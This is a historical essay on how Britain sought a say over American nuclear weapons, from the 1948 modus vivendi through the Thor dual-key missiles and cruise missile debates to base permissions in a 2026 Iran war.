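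Under the terms published in the State Department's documents for 1948, all the Congo ore would go to the United States for two years. The Americans needed 2,547 tons in each year and could draw on the British stock if the Congo did not supply enough. Britain could keep 2,030 of its 3,200 tons: 600 to load two reactors, 770 in processing and 660 in reserve. That left about 1,200 tons available to the United States, which also got 250 tons that had been on their way to Britain.

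### A minute instead of a treaty

On the morning of 7 January 1948 Lovett showed Vandenberg and Hickenlooper the final texts. Vandenberg was relieved and offered congratulations. That afternoon the Combined Policy Committee met at Blair House, where each of the three governments said it intended to proceed on the basis of a working arrangement called the modus vivendi.

The document does not mention the bomb. Its first paragraph declares all atomic agreements between the three governments, or any two of them, "null and of no effect", with four exceptions: an arrangement on patents, the joint uranium trust, some letters about Brazil, and a public declaration of November 1945. Neither the Quebec Agreement nor the disputed promise of "full and effective cooperation" was among the exceptions, so the right of consent and the promise both ended.

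| Subject | Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Modus vivendi, 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Using the bomb against each other | Forbidden | No provision |
| Using it against others | Needed the other's consent | No provision |
| Giving information to others | Needed the other's consent | Needed prior consultation |
| British industrial benefits | On terms set by the president | No provision |
| Sharing information | Full in research, case by case for large plants | Agreed areas only, within each country's law |
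| Combined Policy Committee | Created | Continued |

At the same meeting, the committee approved nine areas for sharing information, including health and safety, the research uses of isotopes, the extraction of uranium and plutonium, the properties of reactor materials, and experience with low-power research reactors. The eighth area was the design of natural-uranium reactors "in which the power generated is not wasted", in the words of a State Department note. This was useful to Britain, which was planning its first large reactors, but bomb design was not on the list. Approving an area also did not guarantee that any particular information would be shared. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, feared giving open-ended approval, and his colleagues reassured him that each exchange would come back to them for a decision.

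On 21 January, Lovett told the Joint Committee why the agreement took the unusual form of a modus vivendi. His lawyers had advised him that this was an informal, temporary arrangement that did not need the Senate's approval. It would last until the world agreed on international control of atomic energy. By entering it in the minutes, the three governments also avoided registering it with the United Nations. The British had proposed much the same method in 1946, but the Americans had rejected it. Lovett contrasted the agreement with the "mysterious under-cover arrangements" of the war, and this time the leading legislators did know what had been agreed, though he hoped not to have to give each member of the committee a copy.

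He also told them that the exchange of information was "heavily loaded in our favor". He said the old clause appeared to bind the United States "to consult with" Britain, which understated the obligation. In 1984 the British prime minister told Parliament that the modus vivendi was never a formal agreement between governments and that nobody had formally ended it (Hansard (1984)).

### Why the British agreed

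Britain's need for American aid is the simplest explanation, and it fits the timing well. Lovett had told the British why he was in a hurry, and they could see what an angry Congress might do to the Marshall Plan. But the pressure seems to have mattered mainly for the uranium, which the Cabinet at first refused to give up and then conceded. There is no sign of a similar struggle over the consent clause. Makins had been willing to drop it early in 1947, months before Marshall proposed his plan in June and before Vandenberg had heard of the clause. Makins may have been speaking only for himself, but his answer suggests that British officials did not regard the clause as essential.

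The Labour government may have thought the veto worthless. When Churchill accused it in 1954 of throwing away his Quebec Agreement, Attlee replied that the agreement had been a personal bargain with a president who had since died, and that the Senate had never been consulted. His colleague Herbert Morrison called it "the heads of a memorandum". Eden, once again Foreign Secretary, answered that there was no such thing as a personal agreement in diplomacy. A week later Churchill insisted that it had been "a solemn, formal, and official agreement", annulled on 7 January 1948 (Hansard).

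Attlee and Morrison were defending themselves against a political attack, so their speeches are weak evidence of what they believed in 1947. The Americans did not treat the clause as worthless. Forrestal wanted to know in September 1947 whether it still bound the United States, and in December 1950 Lovett recalled that ending it had been a prominent aim of the talks, according to a note attached to the *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950). British ministers could reasonably doubt that the clause would stop an American president in a war, but they could still have asked for substantial concessions in return for cancelling it.

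In return for giving up the veto, the British probably wanted renewed cooperation. Makins had set that condition at the start, when he spoke of a larger settlement, and he had told Acheson that American data would save Britain time, money and effort. At Blair House the British ambassador, Lord Inverchapel, welcomed "a new and hopeful chapter" and said that Britain expected the partnership to grow rapidly. The Americans had encouraged him. Forrestal had called the three countries partners, and Lilienthal had presented the nine areas as only a beginning.

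Britain was also making a bomb of its own. In March 1948 its embassy told the Americans that the work had been going on for about a year and a half. Britain could therefore expect to gain more from reactor data than from a veto over American weapons. Ending the clause also freed Britain to use a future bomb without American consent, though it isn't clear that British ministers gave this much thought.

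Britain made a poor bargain if its aim was cooperation. It lost its right of consent for good and gave up its share of the Congo ore for two years, in return for information that the Americans could withhold item by item. The Americans soon began to argue about whether to withhold it. In the summer of 1948 three American scientists visited the British atomic establishments and reported that the planned reactors were designed more for plutonium than for electricity. Strauss wanted to reopen the whole question of sharing information. Lovett answered that the Americans had assumed during the talks that Britain would work on weapons, and the other commissioners outvoted Strauss, but by late August one of them told Lilienthal that technical cooperation was in deep trouble. According to Arneson's later summary, the United States consistently got most of the ore, British stocks fell to what current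 operations needed, and the Americans shared less information than the British wanted.

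## Did consultation and control of bases give Britain a say after 1948?

The modus vivendi of January 1948 left Britain without a formal say over American atomic bombs. American bombers used airfields in Britain, so in a general war the Soviet Union would have had good reason to attack the country early. British governments wanted the Americans to consult them before using the bomb anywhere, and wanted control over what American forces did from British soil. Control over the bases was easier to get because Britain owned them.

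### A promise Truman would not write down

At the end of November 1950, during the Korean War, press reports of a Truman news conference suggested that he was considering using the atomic bomb in China. Attlee flew to Washington. In a briefing paper for the talks, printed with Jessup's record of them, American officials predicted that Attlee would oppose any use of the bomb without consultation, and probably without British agreement. They advised Truman to make no commitment that restricted American action, and suggested that he instead stress his wish to avoid using the bomb and to stay in step with Britain.

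On 7 December Truman went further than his officials had advised. After a private talk with Attlee, he told the full meeting that the two governments had always been partners on the bomb and that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because "if a man's word wasn't any good", writing it down would not improve it, and Attlee thanked him. Philip Jessup, an American ambassador, made only one copy of his note of the exchange and kept it out of the official account of the talks.

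Truman's advisers changed the wording the next day. Shortly after noon Truman left the meeting for his office, where he, Acheson, Lovett and a few others discussed what the joint communiqué should say about the bomb. Lovett reminded them how strongly Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had objected to Britain's old right of consent. The group settled on two sentences, which Acheson cleared with the British ambassador, Sir Oliver Franks. Arneson said that he had drafted them, but Acheson's memoirs credit Franks, according to Jones (2011) in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*. In the communiqué Truman said he hoped that world conditions would never call for the bomb, and that he wished to keep the prime minister informed of developments that might change the situation.

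Truman's spoken promise was much stronger than the communiqué. He promised not to consider using the bomb without consulting Britain, which would have let the British argue with him before he made up his mind. The communiqué expressed only a "desire" to keep them informed, which is hardly a commitment.

The two governments then quarrelled over the minutes. An American official, Wayne Jackson, found that the British record of the 7 December meeting included Truman's original promise. The Americans wanted it deleted because Truman had since corrected himself and so changed the record of the conference. The British refused to alter their own files but removed the passage from the copy they exchanged with Washington. Arneson also told a British diplomat that the communiqué set out the American position, "no more and no less". Britain therefore had a record of the promise, but the American government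 did not recognise it. The promise also rested on Truman's word, and he left office in January 1953.

### A matter for joint decision

Britain did better with the bases. In October 1951, shortly before Attlee lost office, the two governments agreed how to decide on the use of American bases in Britain. A later prime minister told the Commons that the understanding "depended upon no formal document" (Hansard, 12 December 1957). Churchill and Truman confirmed it in a published communiqué in January 1952 (The American Presidency Project). In an emergency, the use of the bases "would be a matter for joint decision" by the two governments, based on the circumstances at the time.

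The wording covers more than nuclear weapons, as the prime minister told an MP who asked in 1960 which other uses of the bases needed a joint political decision (Hansard, 26 May 1960). But it applies only to bases in Britain. Attlee had gone to Washington worried about an atomic attack on China, which American bombers could have made from the Pacific without using British bases.

The two governments did not define an emergency or settle what would happen if they disagreed. On the natural reading, each had a veto, because a decision cannot be joint when one side opposes it. But the text does not contain the word "consent", which the Quebec Agreement had used, and an American president in a hurry could have argued that he had promised only a joint discussion. The MP Sydney Silverman raised almost exactly this problem in December 1951, when he asked whether the bombers would have to leave if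 the United States entered a war that Britain wanted to stay out of. Hansard for 6 December shows that Churchill answered by repeating the formula word for word.

The vagueness probably helped both sides. Only the president could authorise the use of an American atomic bomb, so no American government could easily admit that a British prime minister shared the decision. A British government could tell voters that no bomber would attack from Britain without its agreement. The arrangement may also include more than the published sentence. Al Carns, a defence minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that classified agreements apply to American use of bases "in some areas", according to Parallel Parliament's *USA* (2026).

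### The talks of 1950 to 1954

The British kept asking for a wider promise, a formal agreement that consultation would come before any use of the bomb. The Americans were determined to keep the freedom to decide alone. Jones calls the talks that followed "a prolonged and uneasy dialogue". In August and September 1951 Franks and Air Chief Marshal Sir William Elliot, who represented the British Chiefs of Staff in Washington, discussed atomic warfare with American officials, including General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. After Churchill's visit in January 1952 the British chiefs tried and failed to get more information through Elliot.

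Eden, again Foreign Secretary, raised the subject with the new Eisenhower administration in March 1953 and again that October. By then the two governments disagreed about how to regard atomic weapons. At a conference in Bermuda in December 1953, President Eisenhower told several of the British that he saw no reason to distinguish them from conventional weapons. He also told Churchill that if the communists deliberately broke the armistice in Korea, "we would expect to strike back with atomic weapons at military targets". He did not expect to bomb cities.

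Eisenhower had given the British earlier notice than many allies get, so they could object while the attack was still hypothetical. Eden wrote to Churchill about it the same day. But if the atomic bomb was just another weapon, it was hard to see why the United States should need anyone's permission to use it in a war it was already fighting.

Jones nevertheless thinks British views could restrain the Americans. Washington was impatient with British caution, but it recognised an overriding need for allied support in a general war. This argument is plausible for a war with the Soviet Union, in which the Americans planned to rely on British airfields. It is less convincing for a limited war in Asia, where they needed British help less, and the two governments were most likely to disagree over Asia.

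### Forty minutes to decide

The joint-decision formula did not say who would decide, or how fast. In April 1958 Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suggested to Eisenhower that the two governments work out a procedure. *Launching of Nuclear Reprisal*, a British Embassy note of May 1958, warned that radar might give as little as forty minutes to decide whether to launch, and that nobody could count on intelligence to add to that. The note added that there would be even less time once missiles replaced bombers as the main threat, and that the two governments would then need different arrangements.

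Robert Murphy, for the United States, and Sir Patrick Dean, for Britain, signed the resulting *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* on 7 June 1958. It works roughly as follows:

1. One or both governments learn that a Soviet attack is likely or under way, and they alert their forces.
2. On warning of an actual attack, the head of the American Strategic Air Command may launch his alert bombers. They fly towards their targets but may not pass a fixed line without a further order.
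3. The president and the prime minister speak to each other personally and make the joint decision.
4. Each then gives orders through his own chain of command. The president authorises the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to carry out their war plans, and the prime minister authorises the chairman of the British Chiefs of Staff.

The procedure covered the Strategic Air Command's units in Britain and the Thor missiles that the United States was about to supply to the Royal Air Force. It also covered British bombers carrying a type of nuclear weapon that censors have deleted from the published text. These weapons were presumably American, since the embassy's note had described the British bomber force as under sole British control. If so, the United States had a veto over part of Britain's force as well. Murphy and Dean left tactical bombers for later review, although using their bases in Britain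 still required a joint decision.

The report strengthened Britain's position in one respect. Murphy signed a text that called the joint decision "required", which made it harder for an American government to treat the 1952 formula as a courtesy. The report also named two people who could decide quickly, whereas Britain had taken nine weeks to agree under the old consent clause.

In other respects the veto was weak. American bombers could be in the air before the prime minister answered the telephone. Britain's control of the runways would then be useless, and a British refusal would work only if the president respected it and withheld the order to continue. In the declassified text, the Joint Chiefs act "upon the President's authorization", and no step requires an American commander to check that Britain has agreed. The procedure also covered only retaliation, though a British government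 would have had most reason to refuse if the West decided to use strategic nuclear weapons first. The British note assumed that there would be time for normal consultation in that case.

Murphy and Dean also recorded two limits on what Britain could stop. The procedure did not apply to American forces outside the United Kingdom, and the United States kept the right to withdraw its air units from Britain and send them elsewhere.

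### Libya, 1986

No government has had to use the procedure for a nuclear war, but the understanding on bases has mattered in conventional conflicts. In April 1986 American bombers flew from bases in England to attack Libya, with Margaret Thatcher's permission. The historian John Saville, a critic of the American presence, thought the raid began to make more of the public aware of how extensive that presence was. According to Hansard for 21 May 1986, an MP asked the government to publish the agreement governing American conventional weapons in Britain, and the defence minister John Stanley referred him to the communiqué of January 1952.

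By 1986 the British government was applying a sentence from the early Cold War to one night's bombing in North Africa. Because Thatcher agreed, the raid doesn't show what a British refusal would have done. A refusal would probably have made the attack smaller without preventing it, since aircraft from American carriers also took part. France and Spain did refuse to let the bombers cross their territory, and the bombers took a longer route around them.

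### Iran, 2026: from refusal to permission

The Iran war tested a British refusal. The War Zone's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers' Role* describes a similar situation in June 2025, when Britain indicated that the United States would need its approval to bomb Iran from Diego Garcia, a joint base on a British-held island in the Indian Ocean. The Americans never asked for approval, but they told London about the attack in advance and flew their B-2 bombers from Missouri to Iran and back.

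In February 2026 Trump was considering a campaign against Iran that might last a week, so bases nearer to Iran mattered far more. On 17 February he and Starmer spoke by telephone about his ultimatum to Iran. On 19 February The Times reported that Britain had not agreed to let the United States use Diego Garcia or Fairford, an air base in Gloucestershire. Ministers feared that if Britain knowingly supported an unlawful attack, it would share responsibility for it.

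On 18 February, between the call and the report, Trump attacked Starmer's plan for the Chagos Islands, which include Diego Garcia. Mauritius claims the islands, and Starmer wanted to secure the base with a 99-year lease. Trump had previously supported the plan, but now he wrote that leases were "no good when it comes to Countries" and that the United States might need both Diego Garcia and Fairford against Iran. The Times reported that he had dropped his support because of the British refusal. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but Trump's post did not mention a refusal.

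The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February without using the two bases. Iran retaliated across the region, and on 1 March Starmer opened the bases for defensive strikes on Iran's missiles. In his *PM statement on Iran* (2026) he said that Gulf states had asked for more help and that at least 200,000 British citizens were in the region. He told Parliament the next day that Britain could not shoot down every missile after launch, and that his original refusal had been "deliberate" (*Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran*). Trump still complained to The Telegraph that "it took far too much time", as reported in AJ Bell's *UK's Keir Starmer in row with Donald Trump over Iran strikes decision*.

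Starmer had given conditional consent, which Churchill's government did not try in 1945. According to the UK government's summary of its legal position (2026), the permission covered "specific and limited defensive action" against missile facilities that had been involved in strikes on regional allies. Chatham House reported that London had negotiated this limit with Washington, but doubted that it could work. Iran might use the same missile site against a Gulf state, Israel and American troops. On the British reasoning, an American pilot from Fairford could attack a launcher that threatened Kuwait but not one that threatened only American troops. Iran also could not tell which American strikes were defensive, and had no reason to treat those strikes differently.

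Britain also seems to have had little means of checking. *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026), by Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against the strikes, describes how an American operations centre assigns the missions. Crews may not get a target until they are in the air, as happened to bombers from Fairford during the 2003 Iraq war. British officers working in such a centre can forbid the use of British aircraft, but the group thinks they probably could not stop an American one. The Ministry of Defence would not tell journalists whether it approved target lists beforehand or checked them afterwards. Parallel Parliament's *Iran* (2026) records that an MP asked about each individual use of a base. Carns replied that Britain considered permissions "on a case-by-case basis", but did not make clear whether a "case" meant one flight or the whole campaign.

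If British ministers approved the campaign and left the individual flights to the Americans, they were told that bombers were leaving but not what the bombers would hit. That would limit a veto whose terms depend entirely on the target. It may also be legally awkward. Human Rights Watch (2026) told the attorney general that Britain's duties over the conduct of the strikes grew with its cooperation and its ability to influence them.

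### How the permission has lasted

On 1 March Starmer limited American use of the bases to protecting countries under missile attack. Eighteen American bombers reached Fairford between 6 and 13 March and began flying missions on the 10th, according to Drone Wars UK. On 20 March ministers also let the bombers use the bases to protect commercial shipping, by striking sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Drone Wars UK noted that ministers had published no legal case for the change.

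A conditional ceasefire followed on 8 April but did not hold, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026*. When American strikes resumed in July, Starmer's outgoing government reconsidered the permission, and officials worried especially about Trump's threats to bomb civilian infrastructure (South China Morning Post's *UK's Burnham faces test as Trump seeks British bases for Iran attack*). Burnham renewed the permission anyway. The Jerusalem Post reported that his government said the existing arrangement already covered the Hormuz missile sites and Iranian warnings had not changed its approach.

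Two prime ministers thus kept the word "defensive" as the war changed. The limit may have had some effect, as Christoph Bergs, an airpower researcher quoted in RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026), expected it to keep the number of flights from Britain modest. But neither prime minister's government is known to have refused a particular mission, and Britain agreed each time the Americans wanted more.

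### What the refusal did, and what it cost

Britain's refusal kept American bombers from using Fairford and Diego Garcia in the opening attack, which killed Iran's supreme leader. It also kept Britain from sharing legal responsibility for that attack, which seems to have been the main reason for refusing. The refusal did not prevent the war, and no one has shown that it caused any delay. By the tests set out earlier, Britain had notice and the Americans recognised its refusal, but it had physical power only over the use of its own bases.

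The refusal mainly meant longer flights for the Americans. Fairford is about 2,500 miles from Iran's western border and Diego Garcia about 2,300 from its eastern one, while the B-2 base in Missouri is some 6,500 miles away, according to The War Zone. A bomber based in Missouri has to fly more than two and a half times as far as one from Fairford, so the same fleet can make fewer attacks and the crews and aircraft wear out sooner. The United States could look for other airfields, but another host state would have had to agree. Doing without the British bases was a substantial handicap in a long campaign, which probably helps to explain why Washington came back to ask for less than it had first wanted. The Americans had already shown in 2025 that they would accept that handicap for a single night's attack.

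The refusal mainly damaged Starmer's relations with Trump, which he had worked hard to protect. Chatham House's *Starmer's handling of Trump and Iran reflects public opinion* (2026) describes repeated insults and warns that a president humiliated by the war might take revenge later. If The Times was right, Britain also lost American support for the Chagos deal. The refusal was easier to defend at home, since 59 percent of British voters opposed the war. Chatham House also mentions complaints from Cyprus and the Gulf states, but these were about Iranian attacks and thin British defences, and would probably have come whatever Britain had decided about the bases.

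Letting the Americans use the bases was dangerous too. Iranian forces had hit the British base at Akrotiri in Cyprus with a drone launched, by Starmer's account, before he announced the permission, so refusing had not kept Britain safe. But the threats to the bases the Americans were using came after the announcement. A minister told the Commons that Iran fired two missiles towards Diego Garcia on 20 March and that neither got close (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 23rd March 2026*). In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared any base used for attacks on Iran a legitimate target. In the autumn the British authorities arrested six men over a suspected attack on Fairford and later released them on bail. Burnham said there were "strong indications" of Iranian involvement, according to *The U.S. Military Struggles to Protect Its Bases Amid Failing Iran War* (Turse, 2026).

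On 4 October the United States flew its twelve B-1 bombers home from Fairford. Trump said leaving them there would only have tempted an attack. Britain had not withdrawn its permission, and the Americans were free to move the aircraft, as Murphy and Dean had recorded in 1958. The United States can use the bombers to attack Iran from its own bases without asking Britain.

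## How did the two keys on the Thor missiles in Britain work?

Britain had a firmer veto over Thor missiles than over the American bombers on its airfields. Thor was an American nuclear missile stationed with the Royal Air Force (RAF) between 1958 and 1963. Launching one required both a British officer's key and an American officer's key, so either government could prevent a launch by telling its officer not to turn the key.

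### Why the missiles came to Britain

Thor had a range of about 1,500 nautical miles, so it could hit targets deep inside the Soviet Union from eastern England but not from the United States. According to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the Americans wanted it as a stopgap until their first intercontinental missiles were ready.

Britain's Air Ministry was sceptical of Thor and feared for Blue Streak, Britain's own missile project, according to Twigge and Scott's *The Other Other Missiles of October*. But Macmillan wanted to repair relations with Washington after the Suez crisis of 1956, and in March 1957 he and Eisenhower agreed on the missiles in principle. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the Americans became keener to get missiles to Europe quickly. The British ambassador, Sir Harold Caccia, thought that "with luck and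 judgement" Britain could turn this to its advantage.

Britain eventually received sixty missiles, three for each of twenty RAF squadrons. The squadrons were spread over four main bases and sixteen disused wartime airfields. Each missile carried a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

### Control that voters could see

The Labour opposition was attacking the government for knowing too little about American nuclear operations in Britain and having too little control over them. In response, the government asked for a paragraph "which would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over any later missiles on American bases. The word "appear" suggests that the government was as concerned with voters as with control over launches. But the draft technical agreement of January 1958 went beyond appearances and set out a two-key system for the first time.

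Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower on 16 February to ask for final changes, including the removal of two provisions from the draft. One would have let American crews man the first squadron if the RAF's were not trained in time, and the other would have kept the agreement in force indefinitely. The Americans also insisted on mentioning Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Macmillan accepted this but added that the two governments would decide "in the light of the circumstances at the time", the phrase already used for the bases. Eisenhower's advisers preferred their own wording but told him to accept.

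The two governments signed the agreement on 22 February 1958. Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain would own the missiles once it could operate them, and British personnel would man them. The warheads would stay in "full United States ownership, custody and control", as American law required. Launching the missiles would be "a matter for joint decision". After five years, either government could end the agreement on six months' notice. The published text does not mention keys, but it does refer to launching the missiles, which is more precise than the earlier wording about using bases.

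Duncan Sandys, the defence minister, told the Commons that a launch would need a "joint positive decision", and stressed that governments, not military commanders, would make it. According to Hansard (1958), Labour's George Brown objected that Britain would have much less control over Thor than over its own V-bombers, since the Americans would keep the warheads. Brown was right. Sandys said that Britain had no plans to make a warhead for Thor, so the missiles would be useless without American agreement.

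Britain had accepted a similar limit on some of its bombers before Thor. The Eisenhower administration had agreed to supply Bomber Command, the RAF's bomber force, with American nuclear bombs and to coordinate the two air forces' plans for nuclear war. The United States kept ownership of the bombs, which British crews would carry in British aircraft. The American veto was weaker than it was over Thor, because the RAF could load British bombs instead. An American custodian could refuse to release a bomb, but the United States had little means of stopping its use once a British crew had taken off with it. However, a government could recall a bomber in flight, but not a missile.

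### From order to launch

Each launch crew had a British launch control officer, a console operator, technicians and one American, the authentication officer. In a war, a launch would have gone as follows:

1. The prime minister's order passed through Bomber Command to the British officer. The president's passed separately, through the American Strategic Air Command and its 7th Air Division, to the authentication officer.
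2. The British officer turned his key to "Start". This began an automatic countdown, in which the equipment checked the target data and aligned the guidance system.
3. The shelter over the missile rolled back and the missile rose upright.
4. Pumps filled it with kerosene and liquid oxygen.
5. The missile switched to its own power supply. The authentication officer turned his key from "Peace" to "War", which armed the warhead.
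6. The tanks came up to pressure, the engine started and the missile lifted off.

This order of events comes from the Harrington Museum. A former launch officer told Twigge and Scott that the crew received the authenticated codes and turned the keys slightly later, in the last phase. In both accounts, the RAF could raise and fuel a missile without American help but could not launch it.

The countdown took about 15 minutes. A crew could pause it about eight minutes from launch, with the missile upright and empty, or about two minutes from launch, with the missile fuelled. The missile could stay fuelled for only two hours before the liquid oxygen froze some of its parts, and it then needed six hours to recover. Bomber Command could therefore keep no more than a quarter of the force at two minutes' notice.

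The two governments first planned to store the warheads away from the missiles. This would have given the Americans much more control over the missiles, because the force would have needed 57 hours to bring the warheads from the store at Lakenheath and fit them. But British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 the warheads were permanently fitted to the missiles. Senator Anderson, who also disputed American custody of bombs loaded on allied aircraft, objected that an ally holding one of the two keys could claim custody as well.

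### Could either side get round the other?

The two vetoes covered only sixty missiles. By 1962 the United States had an estimated 5,000 other warheads that could reach the Soviet Union, and Britain had its own bombs and bombers. Either country could still have started a nuclear war that the other opposed.

The keys were also less reliable than ministers implied. Sandys had told Parliament that the design made an accidental launch impossible, but in 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault on all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to expose weaknesses rather than exploit them.

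Twigge and Scott consider it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto. Only one American took part in each launch, and he could not have run the countdown by himself. About a thousand RAF personnel manned each group of fifteen missiles, so Britain's veto rested more on its crews than on its key. The American veto depended on only one officer and a lock. Because the Americans never fitted Thor with coded locks, Twigge and Scott think it perhaps not impossible that British crews could have armed their missiles in a crisis.

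### The alert of October 1962

The second key controlled the launch but not the preparations for it. In September 1959 the MP William Warbey asked whether British commanders could bring the missiles to 15 minutes' notice without instructions from the two governments. Sandys replied that the question seemed to rest on a misunderstanding and that he had nothing useful to add (Hansard, 1959).

The Cuban missile crisis answered Warbey's question. On the morning of Saturday 27 October 1962, Macmillan told Sir Thomas Pike, the head of the RAF, that he did not want Bomber Command alerted, though it should be ready to act if necessary. Pike told its commander, Sir Kenneth Cross, to be on the alert and to keep his key people on station. At one o'clock Cross's headquarters ordered Alert Condition 3. Of the 60 Thors, 59 were now 15 minutes from launch, compared with about 39 normally on standby.

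Cross decided this alone, apparently without consulting the Americans, although their officers on the sites must have noticed. Those officers took their keys out of the safes and wore them round their necks. Kennedy received a report on the alert state of the American missiles in Italy and Turkey, but not on the Thors.

The political scientist Scott Sagan suspected that Macmillan had not fully known what his forces were doing. Twigge and Scott find no evidence that Cross exceeded his authority, because the rules let him order Alert Condition 3 without asking a minister. They also see no sign that he acted against political wishes, which is harder to accept given what Macmillan had told Pike two hours earlier. Cross worried that the Russians would notice if he readied most of his bombers, and told the Air Ministry that he had held back for this reason. He seems to have had no such worry about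 the missiles.

The alert may have gone further than the official records show. In the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 26* (2001), a former squadron commander recalls that his crews sat in their bombers for several hours that afternoon, five minutes from take-off. Under the plans, the Thors would also have been raised upright if the whole quick-reaction force had been at five minutes' readiness. It is disputed whether any were raised.

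Britain's key gave it no say over what the United States did about Cuba. Kennedy promised to telephone Macmillan before doing anything drastic, but Caccia, by then the senior official at the Foreign Office, warned that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted". Macmillan did try to use the missiles in bargaining, suggesting to Kennedy that Britain immobilise them under United Nations supervision during talks to help the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, save face. Britain could prevent the Thors from being launched without anyone's help, but Macmillan would not make the offer without Kennedy's approval, and Kennedy showed little interest.

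By then the British had decided to retire Thor, which took too long to fuel and was too exposed to survive a Soviet first strike. The last missiles left their stations in August 1963.

### Cruise missiles without a second key

In December 1979 NATO decided to put new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe if talks with the Soviet Union failed. Britain agreed to take 160 cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft. The United States would own and operate them, and Britain would rely on the 1952 understanding about bases.

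Britain could have had a second key, as Peter Blaker, the armed forces minister, told the Commons on 7 February 1983. The American terms required Britain to buy the missiles and their equipment and provide the crews, while the United States supplied only the warheads (Hansard, 1983). Two weeks later the government estimated the price at about £1 billion over ten years, excluding the cost of more than 1,000 crew (Hansard, 1983). Blaker said Britain was satisfied with the existing arrangements and had not asked whether the American terms still stood. When the Conservative MP Alan Clark asked in March whether the offer was still open, Blaker answered that the question did not arise (Hansard, 1983).

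The price of a dual key depended on what the term meant. The government used it to mean that one country owned and ran the missile and another owned the warhead. Margaret Thatcher described Thor in those terms in a letter to the MP David Owen (10 Downing Street (1982)), and Blaker added that such a system did not have to include physical locks. William Rodgers, a former Labour defence minister who had joined the new Social Democratic Party, meant that no one could launch or arm a missile without separate decisions by the president and the prime minister, which American and British personnel would carry out in the firing system. His colleague John Roper thought this required only another communications line to the base. Under their definition, Britain could have had a veto without buying any missiles.

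Blaker replied that no host country had ever had a dual key without owning the delivery system. That was a precedent rather than a technical obstacle, though the Americans might well have insisted on following it.

In private, ministers had other reasons. The minutes of a meeting on 8 March 1983, in the UK Cabinet's *Basing of United States Cruise Missiles* (1983), do not mention the £1 billion. The ministers thought that two keys would deter the Soviet Union less than one. Asking for a second key would suggest that Britain now wanted to restrain the United States rather than ensure that it would defend its allies. If the Americans felt that Britain had lost confidence in them, they might become less helpful over Trident, the submarine missile Britain was buying from them. Italy would ask for a key as well. West Germany could not accept even an indirect share in control of missiles that could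 reach Soviet territory, and would take them only if another European country did so on similar terms. A British key might therefore wreck the NATO plan.

The minutes also record that a president who expected Britain to refuse had many other weapons under sole American control. That is a weak answer to the MP David Penhaligon, who wanted a British government to have a physical "No" over missiles fired from British soil. If a president could easily use other weapons, a British key would have harmed the alliance less than ministers feared.

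The critics had answers to the other arguments. Penhaligon said that a government prepared to spend £10 billion on Trident could afford a key. In November Bryan Gould, a Labour MP, asked what Britain had to lose by requesting one, and whether ministers feared a humiliating refusal. Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, had accused supporters of a key of not trusting the United States. Russell Johnston, a Liberal, replied that an independent British deterrent showed even greater mistrust and cost far more. Heseltine had also suggested that the Americans would demand a key to Britain's own missiles in return. Labour's Denzil Davies twice asked for evidence of this, but Heseltine offered none (Hansard). In December the government denied that its reluctance was connected to the American sale of Trident without a dual key (Hansard), which is hard to reconcile with the March minutes.

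As an alternative to a key, ministers considered sending the prime minister's agreement to the base through British channels, so that an order to fire would not be valid without it. They also planned for RAF personnel to make up as much as two-thirds of the force guarding and manning the missiles. In practice, the missiles could not leave their bases without RAF cooperation. *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles* (Burr, 2021) reports that in the end the two governments updated the Murphy-Dean procedure to cover the launch of cruise missiles. NATO could still move the missiles off their bases in an emergency. In May 1983 Reagan said that neither country would act independently of the other, and called this "a sort of veto power".

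Most of the public wanted more than that. In a November 1983 poll reported in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, 94 percent of Britons wanted dual control, and 74 percent still wanted it at the price the government gave. Many of them must have accepted the missiles, since Ipsos' *Cruise missiles* shows 43 percent in favour of allowing them in late October and 51 percent against. The following April, 65 percent of those questioned did not trust the United States to consult Britain before using missiles based there, according to Press' *Cruise opposition up* (1984).

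## Who controlled the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey?

Italy and Turkey received a similar American missile, the Jupiter, in the early 1960s. As with Thor, an American officer and an officer of the host state were each supposed to hold a key. In settling the Cuban missile crisis, the United States secretly promised the Soviet Union to remove the Jupiters in Turkey. Neither host had a say in that promise, which led to the removal of the missiles from both countries by April 1963.

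### NATO's decision of December 1957

Two months after Sputnik, the NATO heads of government met in Paris and agreed to keep stocks of American nuclear warheads in Europe, "readily available for the defense of the Allies in case of need". They also agreed to place intermediate-range missiles with members that would take them. The month before, according to the US Department of Defense, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had proposed how to divide the work. Americans would have custody of the warheads and maintain them. The host would build the storage sites, protect them from attack and sabotage, and house the Americans. If war broke out, the United States would release the warheads to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, for both allied and American units to use.

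John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told the allies that the warheads would stay "under U.S. custody". The Atomic Energy Act refers to possession and does not contain the word "custody". Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later objected to the new word and to the broader procedures the Pentagon had based on it.

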